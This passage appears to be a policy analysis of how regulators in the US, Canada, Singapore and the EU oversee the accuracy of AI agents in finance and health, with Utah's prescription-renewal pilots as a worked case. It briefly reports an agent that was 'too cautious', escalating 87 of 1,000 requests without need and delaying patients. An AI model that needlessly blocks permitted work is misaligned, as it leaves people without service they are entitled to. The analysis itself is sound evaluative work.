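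On 4 November the OCC (2026) published a framework for its examiners, meant mainly for generative and agentic systems. It calls these systems "super intelligence", following a recent executive order, but the term covers everything that American law already defined as artificial intelligence, so it also applies to ordinary systems.

The framework has sixteen components, including performance monitoring, testing, records and internal audit. It suggests that banks rate an agent's risk by what would happen if it failed, how much authority it has and how closely people oversee it. A simple rules-based agent that can start payments may therefore need stricter controls than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents.

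The OCC's supervisory framework also lets the bank choose the metrics. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that metrics and thresholds may depend on the possible consequences, the agent's autonomy, how much its results are expected to vary and how fast the agent changes. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm.

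Measuring average correctness and detecting rare harmful decisions call for different methods. Experts can get a usable average by checking 400 random decisions, but by the rule of three they would need to check about 30,000 and find none harmful to show that harmful decisions occur less than once in 10,000. For rare events, a bank would do better to have a program search every trace for specific breaches, such as a payment that nobody approved.

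The OCC's supervisory framework sets no enforceable standards, and the agency does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). It will probably affect banks through the questions examiners ask. A bank that cannot state its agent's error rate may struggle to answer them, even though no rule required it to measure that rate.

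### Canada and Singapore include agents

Canada's financial supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), took the opposite approach and explicitly included AI in its *Guideline E-23*, which takes effect on 1 May 2027 and applies to insurers as well as banks. The previous version covered only models that produced quantitative estimates, while the new one covers any model that "processes input data to generate results", according to the law firm DWW. The invented insurer's agent would fit that definition.

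Under E-23, each institution gives every model a risk rating. According to the law firm Blakes, the rating determines how often and how thoroughly the institution reviews and monitors the model, what it has to document and who can approve the model. A reviewer examines the model's soundness, data, assumptions and performance, and may assess the monitoring results. An approver, often a senior committee, typically considers the reviewer's findings before allowing the model into use. The institution also has to choose metrics and thresholds that reveal problems early, according to Protiviti's *Strengthening decision-making with OSFI’s E-23 Model Risk Management Guideline*.

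During consultation, firms asked how they could get approval for changes to a model that is always changing. OSFI replied that each institution should set its own criteria for when a self-learning model has materially changed. An insurer that rents its model could set similar criteria for its vendor's updates. For example, it could run each new version alongside the current one, without acting on the new version's decisions, and treat the update as material if the two disagree on more than 1% of requests. Without such a threshold, staff might class every update as minor and keep quoting an error rate measured on an older version.

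The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued its guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents, and take effect in two steps, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The expectations on oversight and risk management systems apply from 7 October 2027. Those on controls over an AI system's life cycle, which matter more for measuring decisions, apply a year later.

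Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that boards and senior managers are responsible for overseeing AI risk, and that MAS plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance it needs on agents. Firms are also accountable for AI that other companies develop or run for them, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026).

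The consultation draft of November 2025 indicates what MAS wanted firms to measure. Firms would test each system in proportion to its importance, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, and would judge importance by the system's impact, its complexity and their reliance on it, as Mondaq explains. Human oversight would have to allow for automation bias and tired reviewers. Fintech News Singapore adds that firms would have to monitor for drift, set early-warning triggers, be able to switch a system off, and revalidate it after a significant change. The draft therefore covered most events that can make an error rate out of date, but it left each firm to decide how large a change in that rate should trigger a warning.

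### Brokers and trading agents

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body, supervises American brokers under federal law. FINRA has no separate accuracy rule for AI, but in a 2024 notice it reminded firms that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. The most important is Rule 3110, which requires a firm to have a supervisory system reasonably designed to keep the firm within the law.

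In its annual oversight report for 2026, published in December 2025, FINRA warned that AI agents may act without human approval or beyond the authority the user intended, and that their many steps of reasoning can make a result hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data, where to put a human in the process, how to track the agent's actions and decisions, and how to restrict what it can do. For generative AI in general, it mentioned keeping logs of prompts and outputs, recording which model version was in use, and regularly checking outputs for errors and bias.

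These are suggestions, but some related duties are mandatory. Rule 3120 requires a broker to test its supervisory procedures and report the results to senior management at least once a year. A separate Securities and Exchange Commission rule requires a broker with direct access to a market to have automatic controls that block orders that exceed preset credit limits or appear to be mistakes. The broker must review those controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them.

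An agent could pass all these controls and still trade on a misread headline. The rules mainly protect against trades that are unlawful, too large or plainly erroneous. Otherwise, a firm is free to make poor investments with its own money. An audit like AStockArena's, which compared each agent's reports with the changes in its account, would give supervisors the kind of trail FINRA describes.

### Accurate reasons for refusing credit

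In lending, the law requires the stated reasons for a refusal to be correct. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, an American lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If the lender refuses, it must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. A letter saying only that the applicant failed to meet internal standards or scored too low is not enough.

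The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". In effect, this requires the reasons to be faithful to the decision. Suppose a lender's agent refuses an applicant because of a recent missed payment, but the letter cites a high debt-to-income ratio. Even if the ratio is high enough to justify refusal, the letter breaks the rule because the ratio did not produce the decision. Regulation B makes no exception for decisions that the lender cannot explain because its software is too complex.

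The rule does not require the lender to test whether its letters are faithful, or specify how to test them. An examiner could not tell from one letter and one file whether the letter was faithful, but the lender could run the kind of test that Arcuschin and colleagues ran on loan decisions. If an applicant's religion had swayed the decision and the letter did not mention it, the letter would give an inaccurate reason and conceal discrimination that the Act forbids.

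A lender may not leave out a principal reason for a refusal, but according to the commentary, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. A lender could therefore lawfully give an applicant four accurate reasons, and the applicant could fix all four and be refused again on a fifth.

Lenders must keep the records of a consumer's application for 25 months after the notice, and applicants can sue for damages. Regulation B does not explicitly require a log of the model version or prompt, so the required records may not be enough to rerun the decision. A lender that wants to defend its reasons in court would be wise to keep more records than the law requires.

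### Medical software before and after release

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Before releasing a moderate-risk product, the maker usually has to show that the product is as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market. The riskiest products need their own evidence of safety and effectiveness. The FDA sets no general minimum accuracy and judges the evidence against the product's intended use.

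The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 on AI in medical devices is unusually specific about how to measure performance. It recommends that makers keep test data separate from training data, explain how they established the reference standard, and report results with confidence intervals and for relevant groups of patients. Such a submission would include much that an accuracy figure alone leaves out, such as who decided the right answers and how many cases there were.

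A maker can also agree on updates with the FDA in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, how the maker will test each one and what result would be acceptable. The maker can then release an update that passes those tests without applying again. The maker proposes the pass mark, but unlike a bank's internal threshold, it is reviewed by an outside regulator before anyone knows whether the new version meets it.

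After a device is released, the FDA mostly relies on reports of harm. Manufacturers generally have 30 days to report a death, a serious injury or a malfunction that could cause either if it happened again, and hospitals have their own reporting duties. Many of these reports go into a public database. Like appeals, they miss errors that nobody notices. The number of reports also cannot be turned into an error rate without knowing how often doctors used the software. The FDA can order a manufacturer to study a product after release, but it does not require a continuous random sample of decisions from every AI device. In September 2025 it asked the public how best to measure how well AI devices perform in real use.

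Some decision-support software falls outside this review. To qualify under a 2016 law, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information about a patient or other medical information, and must give recommendations to a health professional. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its reading of the law and said it would not enforce device rules against otherwise eligible software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

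An agent that acts without a clinician cannot meet the last condition. The exemption assumes that doctors will check the basis of a recommendation, but the experiments on human reviewers give reason to doubt this. A tool with a high error rate can be exempt from regulatory review because a doctor could, in principle, catch its errors.

The hypothetical insurer's agent would probably be outside the FDA's remit for a different reason, which is that it decides who pays for treatment and does not diagnose or treat anyone. In American medicine, an agent's decisions may therefore come under rules on devices, coverage or professional licensing, or, in Utah, under agreements between the state and individual companies.

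### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets binding requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, decide whether they are eligible for public benefits and health services, or assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. The list does not mention claims under an existing private policy. The requirements might therefore not apply to the invented insurer's agent, but they would probably apply to the same agent at a public health service.

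Four articles bear most directly on whether an agent's decisions are correct.

| Article | Main duty | What the article leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 12, logging | The system automatically records events throughout its life | Which details to record, for most systems |
| 14, human oversight | People can understand, override and stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias | What share of errors they should catch |
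| 15, accuracy | The system reaches an "appropriate level of accuracy" and performs consistently | Which metric to use and what minimum to meet |
| 72, monitoring after release | The provider collects and analyses data on performance throughout the system's life | How many decisions to check and how often |

Article 15 does require the provider, usually the company that built the system, to declare in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and which metrics were used. The provider of the invented agent could truthfully declare 94% accuracy without disclosing that a third of the agent's denials are wrong. If the provider also declared sensitivity and specificity, the buyer could estimate the share of wrong denials for its own mix of requests.

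Article 9 requires the provider to test the system before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. The provider can choose a low threshold, but it cannot lawfully choose it after seeing the results. For most of the listed uses, the provider also judges its own compliance, and no outside body has to certify the system before release.

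The user, which the Act calls the deployer, monitors the system in operation and informs the provider about risks. Providers and deployers must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. That may be too short for a review like Michigan's, which covered decisions made years earlier. If a deployer deleted its logs after six months, a later investigator could count the disputed decisions but could not replay them.

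Serious incidents must be reported to a national authority, normally within 15 days and sooner in the worst cases. The authority can also demand documents and logs. A person affected by certain high-risk decisions can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Regulation B is more exact, because its commentary requires the reasons given to describe the factors actually used.

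Technical standards were supposed to fill in the missing detail. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one whose reference the European Commission has published in the EU's official journal, is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025. In October 2025 they adopted faster procedures, aiming to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. The first draft to reach public consultation, that same month, covered how a company manages quality in its work, not how accurate its system must be.

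The delay was a main reason the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act itself lists, such as credit and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Until the relevant date, a provider can ignore the duties in these four articles without breaching the Act, though other laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination, already apply.

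### Accuracy without a number

None of these regimes sets a general error rate above which an agent must stop deciding, and there are good reasons not to. The limit for wrong $20 payments should not be the same as the limit for wrong refusals of chemotherapy, and a threshold that suits one pool of cases may not suit another. The invented agent is 94% accurate at an insurer where 90% of requests are valid. At a second insurer where only 70% were valid, its accuracy would be 91% if its error rates on valid and invalid requests stayed the same. Under a legal minimum of 92%, the first insurer could use the agent and the second could not. Under a minimum of 90%, the first insurer could even use the program that approves everything, since 90% of its approvals would be correct.

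The technology also changes faster than rules do. An opinion article in American Banker argues that generative and agentic AI still need governance, but that the agencies left them out of the 2026 guidance because no fixed framework could keep up. According to the article, SR 11-7 was a defence against bad models, while its replacement also covers the risk of not using models at all. If human reviewers get 15% of cases wrong, a rule that excludes an agent with a 6% error rate would harm the people it was meant to protect. OSFI's *Backgrounder* likewise presents E-23's lack of prohibited techniques as a way to let institutions innovate.

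These arguments justify different thresholds for different uses, but they don't justify having no measurement that outsiders can check. A firm that chooses the metric, the reference standard, the sample and the threshold can make almost any agent pass. An insurer could report accuracy instead of the share of denials that are wrong, or accept an answer if it matches either of two reviewers. Each choice might be defensible, but nobody could compare the result with another insurer's. Another opinion article in American Banker complains that the 2026 guidance leaves bankers to sort out the problems of agents on their own.

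Politicians have raised similar objections. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September state attorneys general urged Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies that had excluded agents from their guidance. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to drop policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. That request concerned AI risks more broadly, but it matters here because flexible guidance depends on examiners who can object when a bank measures badly.

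Even when a regulator names specific metrics, they may not measure whether decisions are correct. CMS's template for prior authorisation, for example, leaves out the share of decisions that were wrong.

In SNAP, the American food-assistance programme, states review a random sample of cases every month, federal reviewers recheck some of them, and the Department of Agriculture publishes an annual error rate for each state. The method is the same whether a person or software made the decision. A 2025 federal law requires states with a payment error rate of 6% or more to pay part of the cost of benefits, starting in fiscal year 2028.

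The payment error rate counts only households that received too much or too little. Households that a state wrongly refused or cut off count towards a separate rate, which carries no financial penalty. A state could therefore lower the rate it is penalised for by having an agent turn away doubtful applicants. The audit of the invented insurer's payments had the same imbalance.

A better rule would fix the method of measurement and let the threshold vary with the use. Regulators could require firms to check a random sample of decisions large enough for a stated margin of error, and to have reviewers judge each case before seeing the agent's answer. Firms would set their limits before seeing the results, and would report wrong approvals and wrong denials separately, along with the reference standard and the model version. The FDA already recommends several of these steps for medical devices,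 and the AI Act requires thresholds to be set in advance. Sampling would be expensive for a small firm, so regulators could let it check fewer decisions and report a wider margin of error.

### The regimes side by side

| Regime and status | What to measure | Who measures | How often | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US banks, 2026 model guidance: not enforceable, excludes generative and agentic AI | Conceptual soundness, outcomes, continuing performance | Staff or outsiders with enough independence | Depends on risk | Bank's management, and examiners on request |
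| OCC framework for examiners: sets no expectations for banks | Average performance and rare harmful events | The bank, with examiners asking questions | Depends on possible consequences | Bank's management and OCC examiners |
| Canada, E-23: applies from 1 May 2027, includes AI | Soundness and performance, against the institution's own thresholds | The institution's model reviewer | Depends on the model's risk rating | Model approver, senior management and OSFI |
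| Singapore, MAS guidelines: apply in stages from 7 October 2027 and 7 October 2028, include agents | AI risks across a system's life cycle | The institution | In proportion to risk | Board, senior management and MAS |
| US brokers, FINRA and SEC rules: binding, but the advice on agents is not | Whether supervisory procedures and trading controls work | The broker | At least once a year | Senior management, and regulators on request |
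| US lending, Regulation B: binding | No test required, but reasons must be specific and accurate | The lender | At each refusal | The applicant, and examiners or courts |
| US medical devices, FDA: binding review, with some decision support exempt | Safety and effectiveness before release, reports of harm afterwards | The manufacturer, with hospitals also reporting harm | Before release, then after reportable events | FDA, with many reports of harm public |
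| EU AI Act, high-risk systems: duties apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Accuracy on declared metrics, performance in use, serious incidents | The provider, with the deployer monitoring use | Before release, then throughout the system's life | Deployers, and national authorities on request or after incidents |
| US prior authorisation, CMS template: binding on the plans it covers | Shares approved, denied and approved after appeal, and response times | The insurer | Once a year | The public |
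| US food assistance, SNAP: binding on states | Payment errors, with wrong refusals counted separately | The state, with federal rechecks | Monthly samples, annual rates | Federal government and the public |

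## A worked case: Utah's prescription-renewal agents

Utah supervises medical agents through contracts with individual companies, and at least one of those contracts sets a numerical pass mark. Under an arrangement called a regulatory sandbox, the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can set aside particular state rules for a limited time so that a company can test a product. In January 2026 the state announced its first contract for prescriptions, with the company Doctronic. Renewals make up roughly 80% of all medication activity, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that a Utah resident pays $4 to have Doctronic's agent consider a renewal request.

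### What the agent decides and what it can see

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the agent to renew any of 192 drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. The drugs include treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. The agent may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Both sides signed the agreement in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title.

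A patient first proves their identity and photographs the label of their current medicine. The agent matches the name on the label to the patient, then checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national database of what pharmacies have dispensed. If the database holds a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a physician. Otherwise the agent asks what the drug is for and whether it is working, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and any blood tests that were due. It then sends either the renewal to a pharmacy or the request to a physician. The patient can ask for a physician at any point, and a pharmacist who doubts a renewal can refer it to one.

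The agent never examines the patient, and a dispensing record shows only what a pharmacy handed over. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what a full medical record might add, such as laboratory results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and notes from recent visits. If a specialist stopped a drug last week, for example, the database may still show it as current, and the agent will learn of the change only if the patient mentions it.

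### Two contracts, one with pass marks

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy later made a similar contract with Legion Health, whose agent will renew prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. Both contracts reduce human review in stages, but only Legion's requires a particular rate of agreement between the agent and the physicians who check it.

| When physicians review | How many cases | Doctronic's pass mark | Legion's pass mark |
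|---|---|---|---|
| Before the prescription goes out | The first 250 | None stated | More than 98% agreement |
| After it has gone out | The next 1,000 | None stated | More than 99% agreement |
| Every month from then on | A sample (5% to 10% of renewals at Doctronic) | None stated | None stated |

Doctronic's contract lists "benchmarks" but sets no value that any of them must reach. They include the share of requests the agent approves, its agreement with physicians, how often patients or pharmacists ask for a physician, customer satisfaction and speed. The approval rate does not show whether the agent's decisions are correct. More usefully, the contract requires the company to report agreement with physicians separately for approved and denied requests, so that a high rate on one cannot hide a low rate on the other.

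The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that companies do not set their own benchmarks, because the state must approve them, and that a tool must usually meet a numerical agreement rate before human review is relaxed. Legion's contract fits that description, but Doctronic's does not make clear what result would have kept its agent from advancing.

Public accounts also disagree about how the review works. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the agent was prescribing without oversight from a doctor, although the contract required a physician to check each early renewal before it went out. The commentary *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) gives the contract's figure of 250 patients in all, while the website techdatorom gave 250 prescriptions for each class of drug. The office has since changed the contract so that each group of drugs advances separately,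 after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. The contract's drug list has nine classes. If these are the groups, advancing all nine will require physicians to check 2,250 renewals before they go out.

### What a 98% pass mark can detect

More than 98% of 250 means at least 246 agreements, so Legion's agent can afford four disagreements. Suppose that over the long run physicians would disagree with it on a share d of requests, and that the cases are independent. Its chance of passing is then the chance of four or fewer disagreements in 250:

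chance of passing = sum, for k from 0 to 4, of C(250,k) × dᵏ × (1 − d)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

The same sum with 1,000 cases and up to nine disagreements gives the chance of passing the later, stricter review.

| True rate of disagreement | Chance of passing on 250 cases | Chance of passing on 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89% | 46% |
| 2% | 44% | 0.5% |
| 3% | 13% | Below 0.1% |
| 4% | 3% | Below 0.1% |

An agent with a true rate of 2% just misses the standard but still has a 44% chance of passing the review before prescriptions are issued. An agent with a rate of 4%, twice the permitted level, would almost certainly fail. The review of 1,000 cases separates good agents from mediocre ones far better, but it takes place after patients have received their medicine.

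If the contract required "at least 98%" instead of "more than 98%", an agent could pass with five disagreements in 250 cases rather than four, and the 2% agent's chance of passing would rise to 62%.

Doctronic's original total of 250 patients was also small for the number of drugs covered. If 250 requests were spread randomly and evenly across 192 drugs, about 52 drugs would have no requests. Real requests cluster on common drugs, so even more drugs would have none. Showing a disagreement rate below 2% for just one drug would take 149 cases without a disagreement, by the reasoning behind the rule of three.

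A high overall rate can therefore hide a dangerous failure. The list includes five drugs that prevent blood clots, and taking one of them wrongly may cause bleeding or a stroke. Suppose four of the 250 requests were for these drugs and the agent got all four wrong. If it got everything else right, its agreement rate would be 98.4%, enough for Legion's pass mark. This is a good reason to count by group, as Utah now does. With 250 requests for the five drugs, each would come up about 50 times, and 50 cases without a disagreement would put the disagreement rate for that drug below about 6%, which is still a loose limit for a blood thinner.

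### From 99.2% to 91%

Before the pilot, Doctronic's main evidence was a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, which it described in its proposal to the state. Doctronic's founders were among the researchers. The agent's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of visits, and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. In at least 18% of visits, the plans matched although the diagnoses differed. This may be reasonable, since many minor infections need the same care, but the researchers may also have used a loose standard for a match.

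Urgent care also differs from renewal because an urgent-care clinician decides what to do about a new complaint, while a renewal depends on whether a treatment chosen months ago is still right. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the study nonetheless impressed the state's Department of Commerce.

The first results on renewals were lower. Over five months, the agent recommended renewal for 72% of requests, and reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations (Fierce Healthcare, *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*). The agent escalated the other 28% (ACDIS, *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*), and physicians judged 69% of those escalations appropriate (TechTarget, *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*). The following table applies these percentages to 1,000 requests.

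| | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent recommended renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| Agent escalated | 193 | 87 | 280 |
| Total | 848 | 152 | 1,000 |

Overall agreement was thus about 85%. The State of Utah told its medical board that the system was generally too cautious and that this was good. The 87 needless escalations support the claim that it was too cautious. They delayed patients somewhat, but they do not offset the 65 recommendations that a physician disagreed with, which matter most once the agent works without prior review.

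Those disagreements may not have been serious. About three months in, all the cases Doctronic had analysed fell between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But these were the company's own analyses, and the physicians who reviewed the renewals also worked for it.

### How 91% becomes 97%

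Agreement on recommended renewals rises from 91% to 97% when a recommendation counts as right if either of two physicians accepts it. Nonalgorithmic notes that the company quotes the 97% figure in public. As with the invented insurer's split cases, accepting either reviewer's answer can raise the score but never lower it.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of what a stricter rule would give. Suppose the second physician, like the first, would accept 91% of the recommendations. Adding the two rates counts every recommendation that both accept twice, so

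share that both accept = 91% + 91% − 97% = 85%

The agent's score could then be 85%, 91% or 97%, depending on whether it must agree with both physicians, one particular physician or either of them. None of these would meet Legion's pass mark of more than 98%.

On the same assumption, the physicians both accept 85% of the recommendations and both reject 3%, so they agree with each other on 88%. This fits the state's statement that clinicians agree with the agent as often as with one another. If two physicians disagree in 12% of cases, an agent can match only one of them in those cases, so its average agreement with the pair cannot exceed 94%, which is below Legion's pass mark of 98%. Psychiatric renewals may be more clear-cut than Doctronic's mixture of drugs. If they are not, Legion's agent can reach 98% only if the reviewers see its recommendation first and tend to go along with it, and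 such a high pass mark would favour a company with deferential reviewers.

Legion has no results to compare yet. On 2 December 2026 it still planned to start its pilot before the end of the year, according to *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah* (Constantin, 2026).

### January to September

On 22 October the public radio station KUER published later figures that Doctronic had reported to the state and the Utah Investigative Journalism Project had obtained. According to Nonalgorithmic's account of them, patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the agent completed fewer than 600.

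That is at most 26%, far below the 72% that the agent recommended for renewal in the first five months. The two figures may have different denominators, because the 72% may leave out requests that ended before the agent reached a decision, for instance when the patient failed the identity check or gave up halfway. The lower figure is the one to use for estimating how often the agent replaces a visit to the doctor.

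By the end of September, at most two groups of drugs can have reached the 250 renewals needed to advance under the revised contract, because the pilot had completed fewer than 600 in total.

Among the renewals that physicians had reviewed, 13 raised safety concerns, and both reviewers disagreed with the agent on each of them. Two physicians rejecting a recommendation is better evidence of an error than one rejecting it and the other accepting it. Calculating an error rate requires the number of renewals reviewed. The rate would be 2.2% if physicians reviewed 600 renewals and 6.5% if they reviewed a sample of 200. If both physicians were still rejecting 3% of recommendations, 13 rejections would correspond to about 430 recommendations, which is at least compatible with the total.

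By autumn, the state was checking the company's figures with the help of ten volunteer clinicians. Outside volunteers have less reason than employees to favour the agent, but Nonalgorithmic points out that their review is not an official audit.

### Who reviews the agent

The most obvious objection to the early results is that Doctronic's own physicians produced them. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, criticised the pilot for publishing little about the system's performance and having no plan for an independent evaluation, according to *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute. Officials have since started an independent review and say they verify a company's key figures, as state law requires. Mello is now on the state's list of healthcare AI advisers.

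Employment can influence even honest reviewers. An agent with a true disagreement rate of 4% would have about ten disagreements in 250 cases. If its reviewers decided six borderline ones in its favor, it would pass a test requiring 98% agreement that it should almost certainly fail.

Doctors were also largely absent from the pilot's oversight at first. Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the state's medical licensing board learned of the programme from the news, and that 11 of its members asked the state in March to halt it. At that time, a five-member board of AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversaw the pilot. The state refused the request, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the licensing board to press for stronger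 safeguards and continued oversight by physicians.

The office removed two drugs from the list, flecainide (for irregular heartbeat) and butalbital (for headache), and now meets regularly with a working group from the licensing board.

### Laboratory results the agent cannot see

Researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine object that public documents do not show that the agent has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes. They add, as quoted by Nonalgorithmic, that "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." The drug list includes levothyroxine, for an underactive thyroid, and sacubitril-valsartan, for heart failure, both of which require blood tests to be used safely.

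In its May 2026 memorandum, the office considered whether to require access to the patient's medical record or a video visit, to recommend one of these and record the reason if a patient declined, or to change nothing. It chose to recommend access. Officials argued that many ordinary renewals are also made without a full record. Utah pharmacists may give an emergency refill based on the dispensing history, and a doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests with little individual review. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so a strict requirement might exclude the people who need the service most, and patients are also harmed when they run out of medicine.

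This is a fair answer to anyone who compares the agent with an ideal doctor. But the office weakened the answer by conceding that past results matter most in long-term illness and that an emergency doctor, unlike the agent, can examine the patient.

The office also argued that the list leaves out drugs that need routine lab monitoring, but the same memorandum gives reasons to doubt this. It names a kidney test as relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug on the list. It also proposes that patients on three of the listed anti-clotting drugs have current lab results on file, and that patients on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, have a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. If Doctronic follows these proposals, the agent will be safer on those drugs, but the proposals do not cover levothyroxine.

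Agreement rates cannot settle this dispute if the reviewing physicians see only what the agent saw. If a patient does not mention a thyroid test that showed the dose was too high, the agent and the physician will both renew the drug, and the case will count as a success.

The state's chosen option could supply a better test. When a patient consents to share their record, a physician could decide the renewal once without it and once with it, and the office could count how often the decision changes. That count would be the most direct evidence of how much the missing information matters, though it would not be an exact error rate for all patients, because those who consent may differ from those who decline.

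### No reported harm

The company also says that the pilot has had no adverse events. If 600 renewals had caused no harm, the rule of three would put the rate of harm below 0.5%, but only if somebody would have noticed every case. The contract requires Doctronic to report the harmful outcomes it learns of. A patient whose kidney function slowly declines on an unsuitable drug may never connect the decline with a renewal, and so may never report it to the company.

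The record is also weak evidence of how the agent performs alone. In July, physicians were still reviewing every renewal before it went out, according to Perrone. If they stopped the unsafe ones, the absence of harm is evidence that the agent and a physician are safe together. To learn how the agent performs by itself, the state should look at the renewals the physicians stopped.

Outside testers who tried to make the system misbehave found potential vulnerabilities. The office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and that firm blocks prevented the agent from supplying controlled substances. Its judgement about typical users applies to patients who answer honestly. An ordinary agreement rate comes mostly from these patients, so it cannot show how well the agent handles patients who answer dishonestly.

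If something goes wrong, the patient may struggle to find out why. The contract requires a log of every decision point, but it exempts the agent from the usual telehealth duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient.

### Outside evaluators and newer pilots

In October 2026 Utah announced further pilots and outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). The state signed contracts with the University of Utah's health system and Intermountain Health, among others (Utah News Dispatch, 2026, *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*). Evaluators approved by the office will now examine new proposals before the office accepts them. The office also says that independent auditing firms and academic health organisations review de-identified records of the agents' decisions and test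 the safeguards. These outside checks answer Mello's criticism more fully than the volunteer review did, provided that the evaluators publish their findings.

Some of the new agents will do more than renew prescriptions. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, reports that they could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. Nolla Health's agent, for example, will diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams for it. At first, two independent physicians must approve every prescription. Physicians can start reviewing prescriptions after they are issued, rather than before, only if there is at least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops" across hundreds of cases. A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy, that requires the agent to hand the patient over to a physician.

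The 95% mark is much easier to meet than Legion's. On 250 cases, an agent with a true disagreement rate of 4% would meet it 80% of the time, but would meet Legion's only 3% of the time. The lower mark may still be sensible, because a poor choice of acne cream does less damage than a mistake with a psychiatric drug. Physicians who judge independently will also disagree more often than physicians who approve a finished recommendation.

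Counting missed hard stops is a useful addition because an agreement rate mixes the errors most likely to cause harm with trivial ones. But the sample size for this measure is the number of patients who should have triggered a stop, not the number who used the service. If 20 of 300 patients should have triggered one and the agent caught all 20, it might still miss up to 14% of such patients in the long run. The evaluators could get a firmer estimate from simulated patients. If the agent stopped for all of 300 simulated patients who should trigger a hard stop, its miss rate on patients like them would probably be below 1%.

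The monthly samples have a similar weakness while a service is small. Newer pilots must review at least 10% of cases, and Doctronic's contract calls for 5% to 10%. At the pace of its first nine months, Doctronic's agent would complete at most about 67 renewals a month, so a 10% sample would contain six or seven. Even if physicians found nothing wrong in a year of such samples, about 80 cases, they could conclude only that the disagreement rate was probably below 4%. Until the service handles more renewals, the state would learn more by requiring a fixed number of reviews each month, with extra cases from the riskiest drugs.
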